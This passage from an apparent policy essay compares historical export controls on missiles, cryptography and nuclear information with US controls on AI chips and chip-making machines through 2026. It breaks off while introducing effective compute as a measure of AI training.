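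Besides the end of Condor II, the Arms Control Association credits the MTCR with the shelving or elimination of missile or space-rocket programs in Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan, and with hampering Libyan and Syrian efforts. But Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and South Korea, four of the seven countries on its list that gave up programs, later joined the MTCR. American policy generally requires new members that are not recognised nuclear-weapon states to give up missiles above the Category I threshold, so some governments may have stopped their programs because they wanted to join.

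Poland and the Czech Republic clearly had this motive. They destroyed missiles they already owned, partly to improve their chances of joining. Export controls could not have taken those missiles away.

South Korea is a clearer case of pressure from an ally. In 1979, eight years before the MTCR existed, it agreed with the United States to keep the range of its missiles below 180 kilometres. The United States accepted a limit of 300 kilometres when South Korea joined the MTCR in 2001, and 800 kilometres in 2012. By 2015 South Korea had tested a missile with a range of 500 kilometres. Its engineers evidently progressed quickly once the limit rose, so the limit had probably held them back more than a lack of technology had.

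Export controls can still be useful, because they can make a program slow and expensive, and a government is more likely to give up such a program. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994), written for the US Congress, concluded that controls cannot completely block the spread of missiles but can gain time for other policies by raising costs. It also stressed that controls depend on international cooperation, because the United States is the only producer of very few of the relevant technologies.

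The timing of controls matters too. India, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan all continued to develop missiles, with varying amounts of foreign help. Once a country can make a basic missile, denying it another basic missile achieves little, although denying it better engines or guidance may still slow improvements.

Gallagher and colleagues apply similar reasoning to hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. Of the five emerging technologies they studied, they judged denial both feasible and desirable only for hypersonic missiles, and only to keep more countries from acquiring them. They thought the Chinese and Russian programs were already too advanced for denial to have much effect.

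## Can a government keep an idea secret by law?

Cryptography, the science of making messages unreadable to outsiders, is the closest historical case to AI algorithms because published ideas can be put to use quickly. A competent programmer can turn a published cipher into working software in days, while India needed about twenty years to fly its own rocket engine even with drawings of a Russian one. From the 1970s to 2000, the US government tried to control cryptographic mathematics and computer code, largely on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own.

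### Two discoveries of public-key encryption

Until the 1970s, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages, and armed forces struggled to manage huge numbers of keys. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, assumed like everyone else that a shared key was unavoidable. *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* is his account of how a wartime Bell Telephone report changed his mind. The report proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line, to drown out the speech for an eavesdropper, and then subtract it. The receiver could subtract the noise without sharing a secret because he had made it himself.

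In January 1970 Ellis proved that encryption without a shared key was possible in principle, but he couldn't find a practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the original primes, which are extremely hard to recover from the product.

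Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, devised a way for two people to create a shared key while an eavesdropper listens. They openly agree on a base *x* and a modulus *q*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends the remainder when *xᵃ* is divided by *q*. The other picks *b* and does the same with *xᵇ*. Each then raises the number received to the power of their own secret number, and both get the same result:

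*(xᵇ)ᵃ = (xᵃ)ᵇ = xᵃᵇ (mod q)*

Suppose *x* is 2 and *q* is 11. If *a* is 3 and *b* is 4, the two people send each other 8 and 5. Both 5³ and 8⁴ leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so their key is 4. With numbers hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper with ordinary computers cannot work out *a* or *b*.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea in June 1976 and essentially the same key exchange that November. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT followed with RSA, of which Cocks's method is a special case. The documents that Ellis lists give these dates:

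| Idea | GCHQ report | Open publication | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared key | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Cocks's method (RSA) | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Williamson's method (Diffie–Hellman) | August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months |

The last figure is too low, because Williamson wrote up the method long after he thought of it. He had described a related scheme in January 1974, so his lead was between three months and just under three years.

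These leads ended without a leak. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, the NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not seen classified material, and Diffie later accepted GCHQ's claim to parallel invention. By the mid-1970s, computer networks were giving academics much the same problem with keys that the armed forces had, so they had a reason to look for the same solution, and tighter security at GCHQ would not have stopped them.

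An NSA official recognised this in an October 1976 memorandum entitled "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret," which Bomgardner describes in *Non-Secret Encryption*. GCHQ nevertheless kept its own discovery secret until December 1997, more than twenty years after the idea became public. We don't know how much GCHQ used its lead, because Ellis deliberately left applications out of his account.

### Pressure on academic researchers

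*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) explains why the NSA worried about open research. Officials expected it to lead foreign governments to adopt ciphers the agency could not break, or to notice weaknesses in the ones they already used. Published research could also shorten the useful lives of encryption machines, which stayed in service for decades. Some of those in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War.

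But the law gave officials little power over cryptographers who had never seen a classified document. Cryptography had no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, warned the IEEE, an engineers' professional society, that publishing papers on encryption might break arms-export law. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts that Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal, but told Hellman, a professor there, that the university couldn't pay his fine or go to jail for him if he lost in court. That October, Hellman presented his students' papers for them at a symposium, because the university could defend a professor more easily than a student. The government took no action. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director,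 denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

The government did have one strong power over private inventors. Under a 1951 law, the Patent Office can forbid an applicant to disclose an invention. It issued such secrecy orders to George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, and to three Seattle engineers with a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, officials lifted both orders in 1978. Most secrecy orders attract less attention. Wallerstein, in *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, counts 243 new orders in fiscal year 1979 and about 3,300 renewals.

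Inman also sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but according to an internal NSA history his bill was "dead on arrival." The agency had more influence over university research funding, because it reviewed cryptography proposals for the National Science Foundation (NSF). But reviewers could not always recognise a dangerous idea in advance. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the NSA had approved the grant Rivest later used to develop RSA. According to the agency's history, the proposal was too general for anyone to spot the threat.

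### The voluntary review of papers

In 1980 a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, together with the NSA's general counsel, began to look for a compromise. They rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary system in which authors could send a manuscript to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA could ask for changes, and authors could appeal to a panel of five, but nobody had to comply. Davida was the only member to dissent, partly because he feared that the system would become compulsory.

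The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* was also critical. It pointed out that atomic scientists had stopped publishing before the Second World War because they saw the war coming, and argued that cryptography had no similar urgency.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes the review as still in effect, with no apparent long-term harm to research, but Inman recalled that it collapsed after about a decade because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Either way, the review seems to have changed very little of what researchers published.

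Wallerstein thought the arrangement suited cryptography because the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year, and because the NSA understood the subject. The agency still worried about missing a single "blockbuster" paper. But by then, Diffie and Hellman's paper and the description of RSA were already in print.

### Export limits by key length

The US government had more success controlling encryption products than controlling papers. US law treated encryption as a munition, and until 1983 every export needed an individual licence from the State Department. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) describes a 1992 deal that gave faster approval to software with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all.

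Encryption with 40-bit keys did not stay secure for long. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that in January 1996 an MIT undergraduate found a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 computer. The same computer would have needed more than 2,500 years to try every 56-bit key, though a government could afford much faster equipment.

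Keys of 56 bits were standard in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government had adopted in 1977 for its unclassified but sensitive data. Declassified documents show that the NSA had tried to persuade IBM, which designed the cipher, to use only 48. The limits on exports rose in stages:

| Date | What companies could export more easily |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys |
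| 1997–98 | DES products, if the maker promised to develop a way of recovering keys |
| September 1998 | Products with keys of up to 56 bits |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after a single review |
| July 2000 | Encryption products for the European Union and several other countries, without a licence |

The government also tried to make stronger encryption acceptable to its investigators. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which used 80-bit keys that federal agencies could obtain, but few customers wanted it.

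### PGP and the Bernstein case

Key-length limits constrained companies that needed a licence to sell abroad, but not people who gave their code away. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year, and prosecutors then dropped the case without explanation.

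MIT Press had meanwhile published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan. Diffie and Landau suggest this helps explain why the case ended. The government never challenged the implied claim that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered the book, but it continued to insist that the same code in electronic form needed a licence.

Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his code online. A district court ruled for him, and so did a majority of a three-judge appeals panel in 1999. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government issued the rules of January 2000 and asked the court to treat the dispute as over. Under those rules, people who posted free source code online generally only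 had to notify the government.

The Supreme Court never decided whether export controls on source code violate the First Amendment. The answer could also affect current rules on model weights and technical data. Bernstein's victories probably made the government more willing to compromise, but they did not establish a general right to publish code.

### What the export controls achieved

The controls did weaken the encryption most people used, even in the United States. American software companies made about half their sales abroad and preferred to support one version of a product. Netscape sold a browser with strong encryption in American shops, but far more Americans downloaded the weaker version it could legally offer worldwide. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 everywhere with a 40-bit module, and many American customers were unlikely to replace it.

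The National Research Council's panel concluded that the controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption around the world, because few foreign companies sold general-purpose software with encryption built in. Major powers could still design their own ciphers. But the panel could not separate the controls' effect from a general lack of interest in security, since encryption was uncommon even in the United States, where no law restricted its use. Inman later said there had been "no demand" outside governments, so less foreign traffic was encrypted than he had feared.

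Knowing the mathematics did not guarantee a secure product either. One survey had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. The panel read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found elementary mistakes, such as a British product that accepted a one-character key. It doubted that specialised American products were any better, so good engineering seems to have been scarce everywhere.

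Diffie and Landau judge that export controls prevented the widespread use of cryptography for forty of the fifty years they were in force. Diffie had argued against the NSA since the 1970s, so he had little reason to exaggerate the policy's success. But widespread use was also easy to prevent in the decades when few businesses wanted encryption.

That changed in the 1990s, when online commerce needed encryption and customers had come to expect 128-bit keys. Foreign programmers could add encryption to open-source software exported from the United States without it. European governments relaxed their own rules after reports that American intelligence was intercepting commercial communications, and a bill to loosen American controls was heading for a vote in the House of Representatives. Part of the NSA had also changed its mind. According to *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications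 Infrastructure* (2015), from the mid-1990s the agency moved from delaying cryptography in private networks to helping companies secure them.

### The *Progressive* case

For nuclear weapons, the government had a law that applied directly to ideas, the Atomic Energy Act. In 1979 it used the act to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on publicly available sources, but a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction. It lasted about six months, until a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* then printed the article.

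Diffie and Landau think the government gave up because it was almost certain to lose. That is hard to know, since a judge had already granted the government an injunction. The outcome hardly mattered in practice, because an injunction against one magazine could not stop other people from reaching the same conclusions from the same sources.

The government also had less to fear from Morland's readers than from Diffie and Hellman's. Anyone with a computer could use RSA once they understood it, but a reader who understood Morland's article would still have needed special materials, years of engineering and an atomic bomb to set off the hydrogen bomb.

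### The Corson report and NSDD-189

By 1980 officials were applying export law to ordinary scientific meetings. Wallerstein describes a conference on bubble memory, a form of data storage, whose organisers learned they needed an export licence to admit scientists from Communist countries. In 1981 the State Department wanted universities to keep a visiting Soviet robotics expert away from production research and from anything the Pentagon had funded. Stanford replied that it couldn't receive him on those terms.

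The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem. In the Corson report, published in 1982, the panel accepted that the Soviet Union was acquiring a great deal of American technology, but found that very little of it came through universities and open scientific communication. The panel concluded that secrecy would slow American research and eventually weaken national security. It preferred to protect the country's lead through faster progress.

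The panel accepted restrictions short of classification only for research that met four conditions:

- The technology was developing rapidly, and basic science could soon lead to applications.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or any other friendly source had equally secure controls.

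Public-key encryption may well have met all four conditions in 1975, when GCHQ was guarding it closely, but it became public the following year. The fourth condition covers people who already have an idea but not people who are about to discover it.

President Reagan adopted much of the panel's reasoning in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, stays unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, an agency should classify the work, and it should consider classification before awarding a grant. The directive distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research, industrial development and production, so it left governments free to control manufacturing know-how, which the Bucy task force had considered most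 important.

Today's restrictions on Americans who support Chinese chip-making similarly exempt fundamental research. But John Krige and Mario Daniels argue in *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* (Issues in Science and Technology) that controls on knowledge are reviving the free-speech debates of the early 1980s.

### When secrecy lasted longer

The design of DES contained a secret that was kept much longer than Cocks's method. Besides the shorter key, the NSA suggested changes that, according to the National Research Council, appear to have strengthened the cipher against differential cryptanalysis. In this attack, a codebreaker compares how small changes in a message alter the encrypted text. Few people knew of it when IBM was designing DES in the mid-1970s. The cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990, so secrecy seems to have preserved this lead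 for about fifteen years.

Only a few people at IBM and the NSA knew about the attack, and IBM agreed to keep quiet. Businesses also had less reason to look for ways to break ciphers than for convenient ways to use them. This can't be the whole explanation, because academics studied DES intensively throughout those years and still took a long time to find the attack.

Before the 1970s most advanced cryptography was similarly easy to keep secret. Few people worked on it, governments paid for nearly all of it, and companies had little use for the results. When a government is the only employer in a field, it can make secrecy a condition of the job. Once companies want the same results, they hire their own researchers, and universities train more of them. In the early 1980s a report for NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, rejected the old assumption that only soldiers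 and diplomats had major legitimate needs for high-quality cryptography. It listed electronic payments, trade secrets and confidential records among the new uses.

The hydrogen bomb met all three conditions for longer. The main principle of the American design dates from 1951, and the law kept a good description of it from the public until 1979. But by 1968 the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs. Each had its own government laboratories and a strong reason to find the answer, so the American law did not stop them from working it out.

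## How have controls on AI chips and chip-making machines worked since 2022?

AI chips are easier to control than encryption software was, because very few companies can make the best ones. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines for it. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to AI chips, the machines that make them and the engineers who keep those machines running.

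### Chips, machines and engineers

In its October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would refuse most applications to export AI chips above a certain performance, or computers containing them, to China. Exporters also need a licence for any item under US export law, including chip-making machines, if they know it is going to a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, according to The National Law Review.

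Other governments also control chip-making machines. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019 (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). In 2023 it extended the controls to ASML's best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use an older form of lithography.

The controls mostly cover hardware, but they also restrict know-how by requiring Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China. Chinese plants already owned many foreign machines in 2022, but relied on the suppliers' engineers to install, adjust and repair them. The licence requirement therefore affected machines that border controls could no longer stop. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China mixed civilian and military industry so thoroughly that Americans could not tell what their work was for.

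Companies reacted within days. Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* reported that three American toolmakers were withdrawing staff from China's most advanced memory chip maker. ASML told its employees in the United States, including foreigners living there, to stop serving Chinese customers. eeNews Europe expected this to hurt output significantly, because chip plants run around the clock and any stopped machine delays production.

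The effect of withdrawing engineers probably fades as a plant's own staff learn to do the work. This control also has a large gap. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that American toolmakers are barred from servicing machines in advanced Chinese plants, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are still allowed to.

The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would close this gap. It names five Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC, the country's biggest chipmaker. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would restrict servicing, spare parts and technical support for those companies' existing machines, and ban sales of the more advanced "immersion" DUV machines to anyone in China. If the allies did not adopt similar rules, the United States could extend its own law to their machines. In early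 December 2026 Congress was still deciding whether to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

### Which chips American companies may sell

The 2022 limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold China versions with slower connections. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped that test. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* sets out the two measures that replaced it. Total processing performance (TPP) multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The second measure takes account of the chip's size:

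*performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres*

The strictest limit covers any chip with either a TPP of at least 4,800 or both a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. For example, it covers a chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres, because the chip has a density of 6, even though its TPP is half the 4,800 threshold. The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a banned one.

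Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fit within the export limits. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it anyway, which led to a $5.5 billion charge for Nvidia. The government cleared the chip for sale a few months later. In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much more capable chip.

The new policy took effect in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips sold to American customers for use at home, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 per cent tariff. The Chinese government also had to let the chips in:

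| Date | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Government starts to review H200 licences case by case | Officials tell large companies they can prepare orders |
| February 2026 | First licence, for a small quantity | No decision on imports |
| March 2026 | Nvidia restarts production for China | Nvidia reports that Chinese authorities have given clearance |
| May 2026 | Ten companies have approval to buy | Companies hold back after official guidance; no deliveries |
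| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping | About 600,000 H200s wait in Hong Kong for import approval |

According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, the Chinese government worried that the chips might have hidden vulnerabilities because they had to pass through the United States. It also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that several large internet companies had still received about 10,000 H200s each, and that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's family in the quarter to 25 October.

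American officials seem to have hoped that selling the H200 would keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia while the newest chips stayed in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. This resembles the Bucy task force's advice to release products once they are no longer the latest. By late 2026 the Chinese government had largely defeated the plan by limiting imports, so we can't blame American controls alone for any shortage of Nvidia chips in China that year.

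### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can rent time on a chip in a foreign data centre instead of importing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that selling computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. A November 2026 rule largely reversed this for AI chips (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

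Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100s, a small number for companies that train large models. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such companies.

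The same rule formally cancelled a set of controls from January 2025 that the government had never enforced. These included a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The American government therefore extended its hardware controls to rented computing while dropping its main control on trained models.

### Chinese chip production

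Without EUV machines, SMIC makes advanced chips by exposing the same layer several times with DUV machines. This takes longer, and each extra step can introduce errors. Industry insiders cited by Hindustan Times estimate that only about 40 per cent of the resulting chips work, compared with the usual 80 per cent. At those rates, SMIC has to process twice as many wafers as a typical competitor to get the same number of working chips.

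SMIC can partly make up for this by using more machines. Chinese companies spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. By one estimate they have at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023. China accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024, which suggests buyers were stocking up before governments tightened the rules further.

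More machines don't help SMIC make smaller circuits. An analyst at the broker Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their current tools. The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade* says that China's most advanced production is still mostly at around 7 nanometres, a generation of chip technology that leading companies reached in about 2018. Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, are moving to 2 nanometres.

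Estimates of how many AI chips China makes vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Press reports a few months later said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main model in 2026. If those reports were right, there were as many H200s waiting in Hong Kong as Huawei planned to make of that model in a year, and each H200 was faster.

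Some of Huawei's chips were made outside China. In early 2025 American officials told researchers in Washington that TSMC had unknowingly made more than two million dies for Huawei's AI processors, ordered through a front company. Huawei could keep packaging this supply for a year or more, so its 2025 sales are a poor guide to what Chinese plants could make.

### Smuggling and shortages

Smugglers also brought Nvidia chips into China. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, estimated that they had delivered between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. These figures are very uncertain, but the central estimate is large compared with Kessler's figure for Huawei, so smuggling probably weakened the chip controls considerably. Still, buyers of smuggled chips usually pay more and can't rely on Nvidia for repairs.

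Chinese developers have still complained of shortages. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. He had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective, though he might have wanted an excuse for any future failure. Three people who spoke to Reuters about China's chip industry in 2025 also said export controls had limited Huawei's production of advanced chips.

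### The Shenzhen prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in early 2025. The machine filled nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The account rests mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project.

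Former ASML engineers built the prototype, and the two people said that copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. Many were recently retired and born in China. At least some worked under false names, and one was surprised to receive an identity card in a name that wasn't his. Since 2019, China's government had offered semiconductor experts working abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit was Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, whose research team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

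ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, so the team probably had no complete machine to take apart. The team used parts from older ASML machines, second-hand parts from ASML's suppliers, and restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble parts of EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and the graduates earn a bonus if they succeed.

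The project had experienced people and some of the hardware, which put it in a better position than the British scientists who had to reconstruct the Nagasaki bomb largely from memory. It also exposed a weakness in the controls on services, since the American rule does not apply to a Chinese citizen who used to work for ASML in the Netherlands. ASML's employees sign confidentiality agreements, but these are hard to enforce abroad. In 2019 the company won $845 million from a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continues to operate in Beijing with government support.

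### From a prototype to a production machine

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and chips made with its EUV machines first went on sale in 2019. The Chinese government wants working chips from the Shenzhen machine by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. China can move faster than ASML did because it already knows that EUV works and which approach succeeded. Soviet bomb designers had a similar advantage after 1945.

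The optics seem to be the biggest obstacle. An EUV machine produces light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, then focuses it with extremely precise mirrors that take the German company Zeiss months to make. The Shenzhen team has struggled to obtain comparable optics.

A prototype also needs enough light to work quickly. In October 2026 a Shanghai company, Langdao Silex, unveiled an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. ASML's first production machines used light sources of about 250 watts, roughly 17 times as much. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, says the Langdao Silex source is three to five years from mass production and that its main problems are power and long-term stability.

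Chipmakers also need suitable masks to carry the circuit pattern, thin films to keep dust off the masks, and light-sensitive coatings for the wafers. Ahn Jin-ho, a Korean specialist in EUV, told The Korea Herald that getting all of this to work together takes "decades of accumulated know-how." He pointed out that Nikon and Canon, which once dominated lithography, never mastered EUV. He doubts that China will have a machine for mass production within ten years.

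Ahn also suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade the United States that controls are pointless. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) quotes him as saying that China announced an older type of lithography machine a few years ago and that he still hasn't heard of a plant using it in mass production.

China has made some progress with those older machines, however. In July 2026, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had begun making immersion DUV machines. It planned to produce about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). The Chinese version still needed more testing.

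Even this machine may depend on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the leading Chinese DUV design uses lenses from Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If the report is right, Chinese engineers can assemble a complicated machine but can't yet replace the component that is hardest to make.

The *Financial Times* also reported that Huawei was funding the toolmakers and persuading chip plants to try their machines. Because one powerful company is coordinating suppliers and customers, China will probably use the parts and people it obtains better than the competing Soviet ministries did.

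### Should the United States sell chips but not machines?

James Lewis, who helped negotiate the agreement that replaced CoCom, favors selling China chips but not the means of making them. In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, he argues that the restrictions on machines set China back years, while the restrictions on chips only sped up its efforts to build its own industry.

The evidence supports him on EUV machines. We can also estimate the delay better than in most of the historical cases, because we know that a Chinese company tried to buy a machine in 2019 and the Dutch government stopped the sale. If the machine had arrived, a Chinese plant might have been making chips with it by the early 2020s. At the end of 2026, no Chinese plant was known to be making chips with an EUV machine. The ban has probably delayed China by several years already, though SMIC's methods with DUV machines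 have reduced the damage.

His claim that chip controls backfire is less convincing. China's recruitment drive and the six-year push for self-sufficiency that produced the EUV prototype both began in 2019, three years before the controls on AI chips, but about when the Dutch government blocked the EUV machine and the United States restricted sales to Huawei. The chip controls surely increased demand for Huawei's products, since companies that couldn't buy from Nvidia needed another supplier. But when the United States offered to sell H200s again, the Chinese government kept most of them out, so looser controls did not restore the old dependence.

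Machine controls can encourage substitutes too. Bernstein estimates that domestic suppliers' share of China's spending on chip-making tools rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. James reports that these suppliers are strong in machines that deposit and etch layers of material, but weak in lithography. How hard an item is to replace may therefore matter more than whether it is a chip or a machine. This is close to the Bucy task force's idea of keystone equipment.

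Lewis has since become more doubtful about controls in general. In a later essay for CEPA, he says the United States has much less power than it once had to deny rivals useful technology. He names controls on the designs of military jet engine components as a rare success, and credits it partly to protecting the know-how needed to build the components.

### The case for restricting both

The MATCH Act's supporters want to tighten the controls on machines while keeping those on chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, told a Dutch newspaper that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. Sales of DUV machines since 2022 support part of his argument. The United States kept Nvidia's best chips from China, but Chinese companies bought the machines SMIC uses to make replacements. SMIC's low yields make the chip controls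 more effective, because China can't quickly replace the imports it loses.

Restricting both has drawbacks. China provided 19 per cent of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and more at some other toolmakers. These sales help fund the research that keeps the companies ahead of Chinese competitors. China also makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. It could not expand that production without new DUV machines.

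A ban on servicing could spread the know-how it is meant to withhold. An anonymous lithography specialist told Hindustan Times that Aishengna would probably take over ASML's machines in China, hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. Buyers often learn little from machines alone, but the Shenzhen prototype suggests that machine parts and experienced staff together can provide a good deal of know-how. The ban would probably reduce output at first, as machines broke down, and speed up Chinese development later. It is not yet known which effect would be larger.

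### Will the controls erode as CoCom's did?

*Hard Then, Harder Now* takes a more pessimistic view, arguing that controls on China are even harder to sustain than CoCom's were. Disagreements among supplier countries support this. The Dutch government wants the MATCH Act withdrawn, and IO+ reports complaints in the Netherlands that Washington demands sacrifices from ASML while letting Nvidia sell chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. China is also a far larger customer than the Soviet Union was.

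Performance limits also become outdated. Lewis recalls that in the 1990s buyers evaded an American limit on computer chips by combining slower ones, and that officials had to keep raising the limit as ordinary chips improved. The density test of 2023 addresses the combining of slower chips, but officials still have to update the limits as chips improve. ChinaTalk noted in 2026 that the government had made no substantive update to its chip and machine controls since December 2024, after three years of regular revisions.

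The EUV ban has held up much better. ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, and it says it has sold none to China. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could turn to Switzerland for grinding machines and to France for milling machines. Controls on goods with several possible suppliers have eroded faster, through stockpiling, smuggling, rented computing and the American government's own concessions. The EUV ban could still fail even if ASML never sells China a machine, because the Shenzhen team is relying on second-hand parts and retired engineers, which are harder to stop than a shipment of 180-tonne machines.

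## Would a rival AI developer be held back more by missing ideas or by missing chips?

American export controls have left Chinese AI developers short of advanced chips, but many of the ideas behind modern AI models are in published papers. A government could instead allow chip exports and try to stop ideas from leaving the country. Which shortage would hurt a rival more depends largely on how many chips a better algorithm can replace.

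### Effective compute

Training an AI model takes a huge number of arithmetic operations, which researchers call its training compute. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, and algorithmic efficiency measures the saving. Effective compute combines the two:

*effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency*

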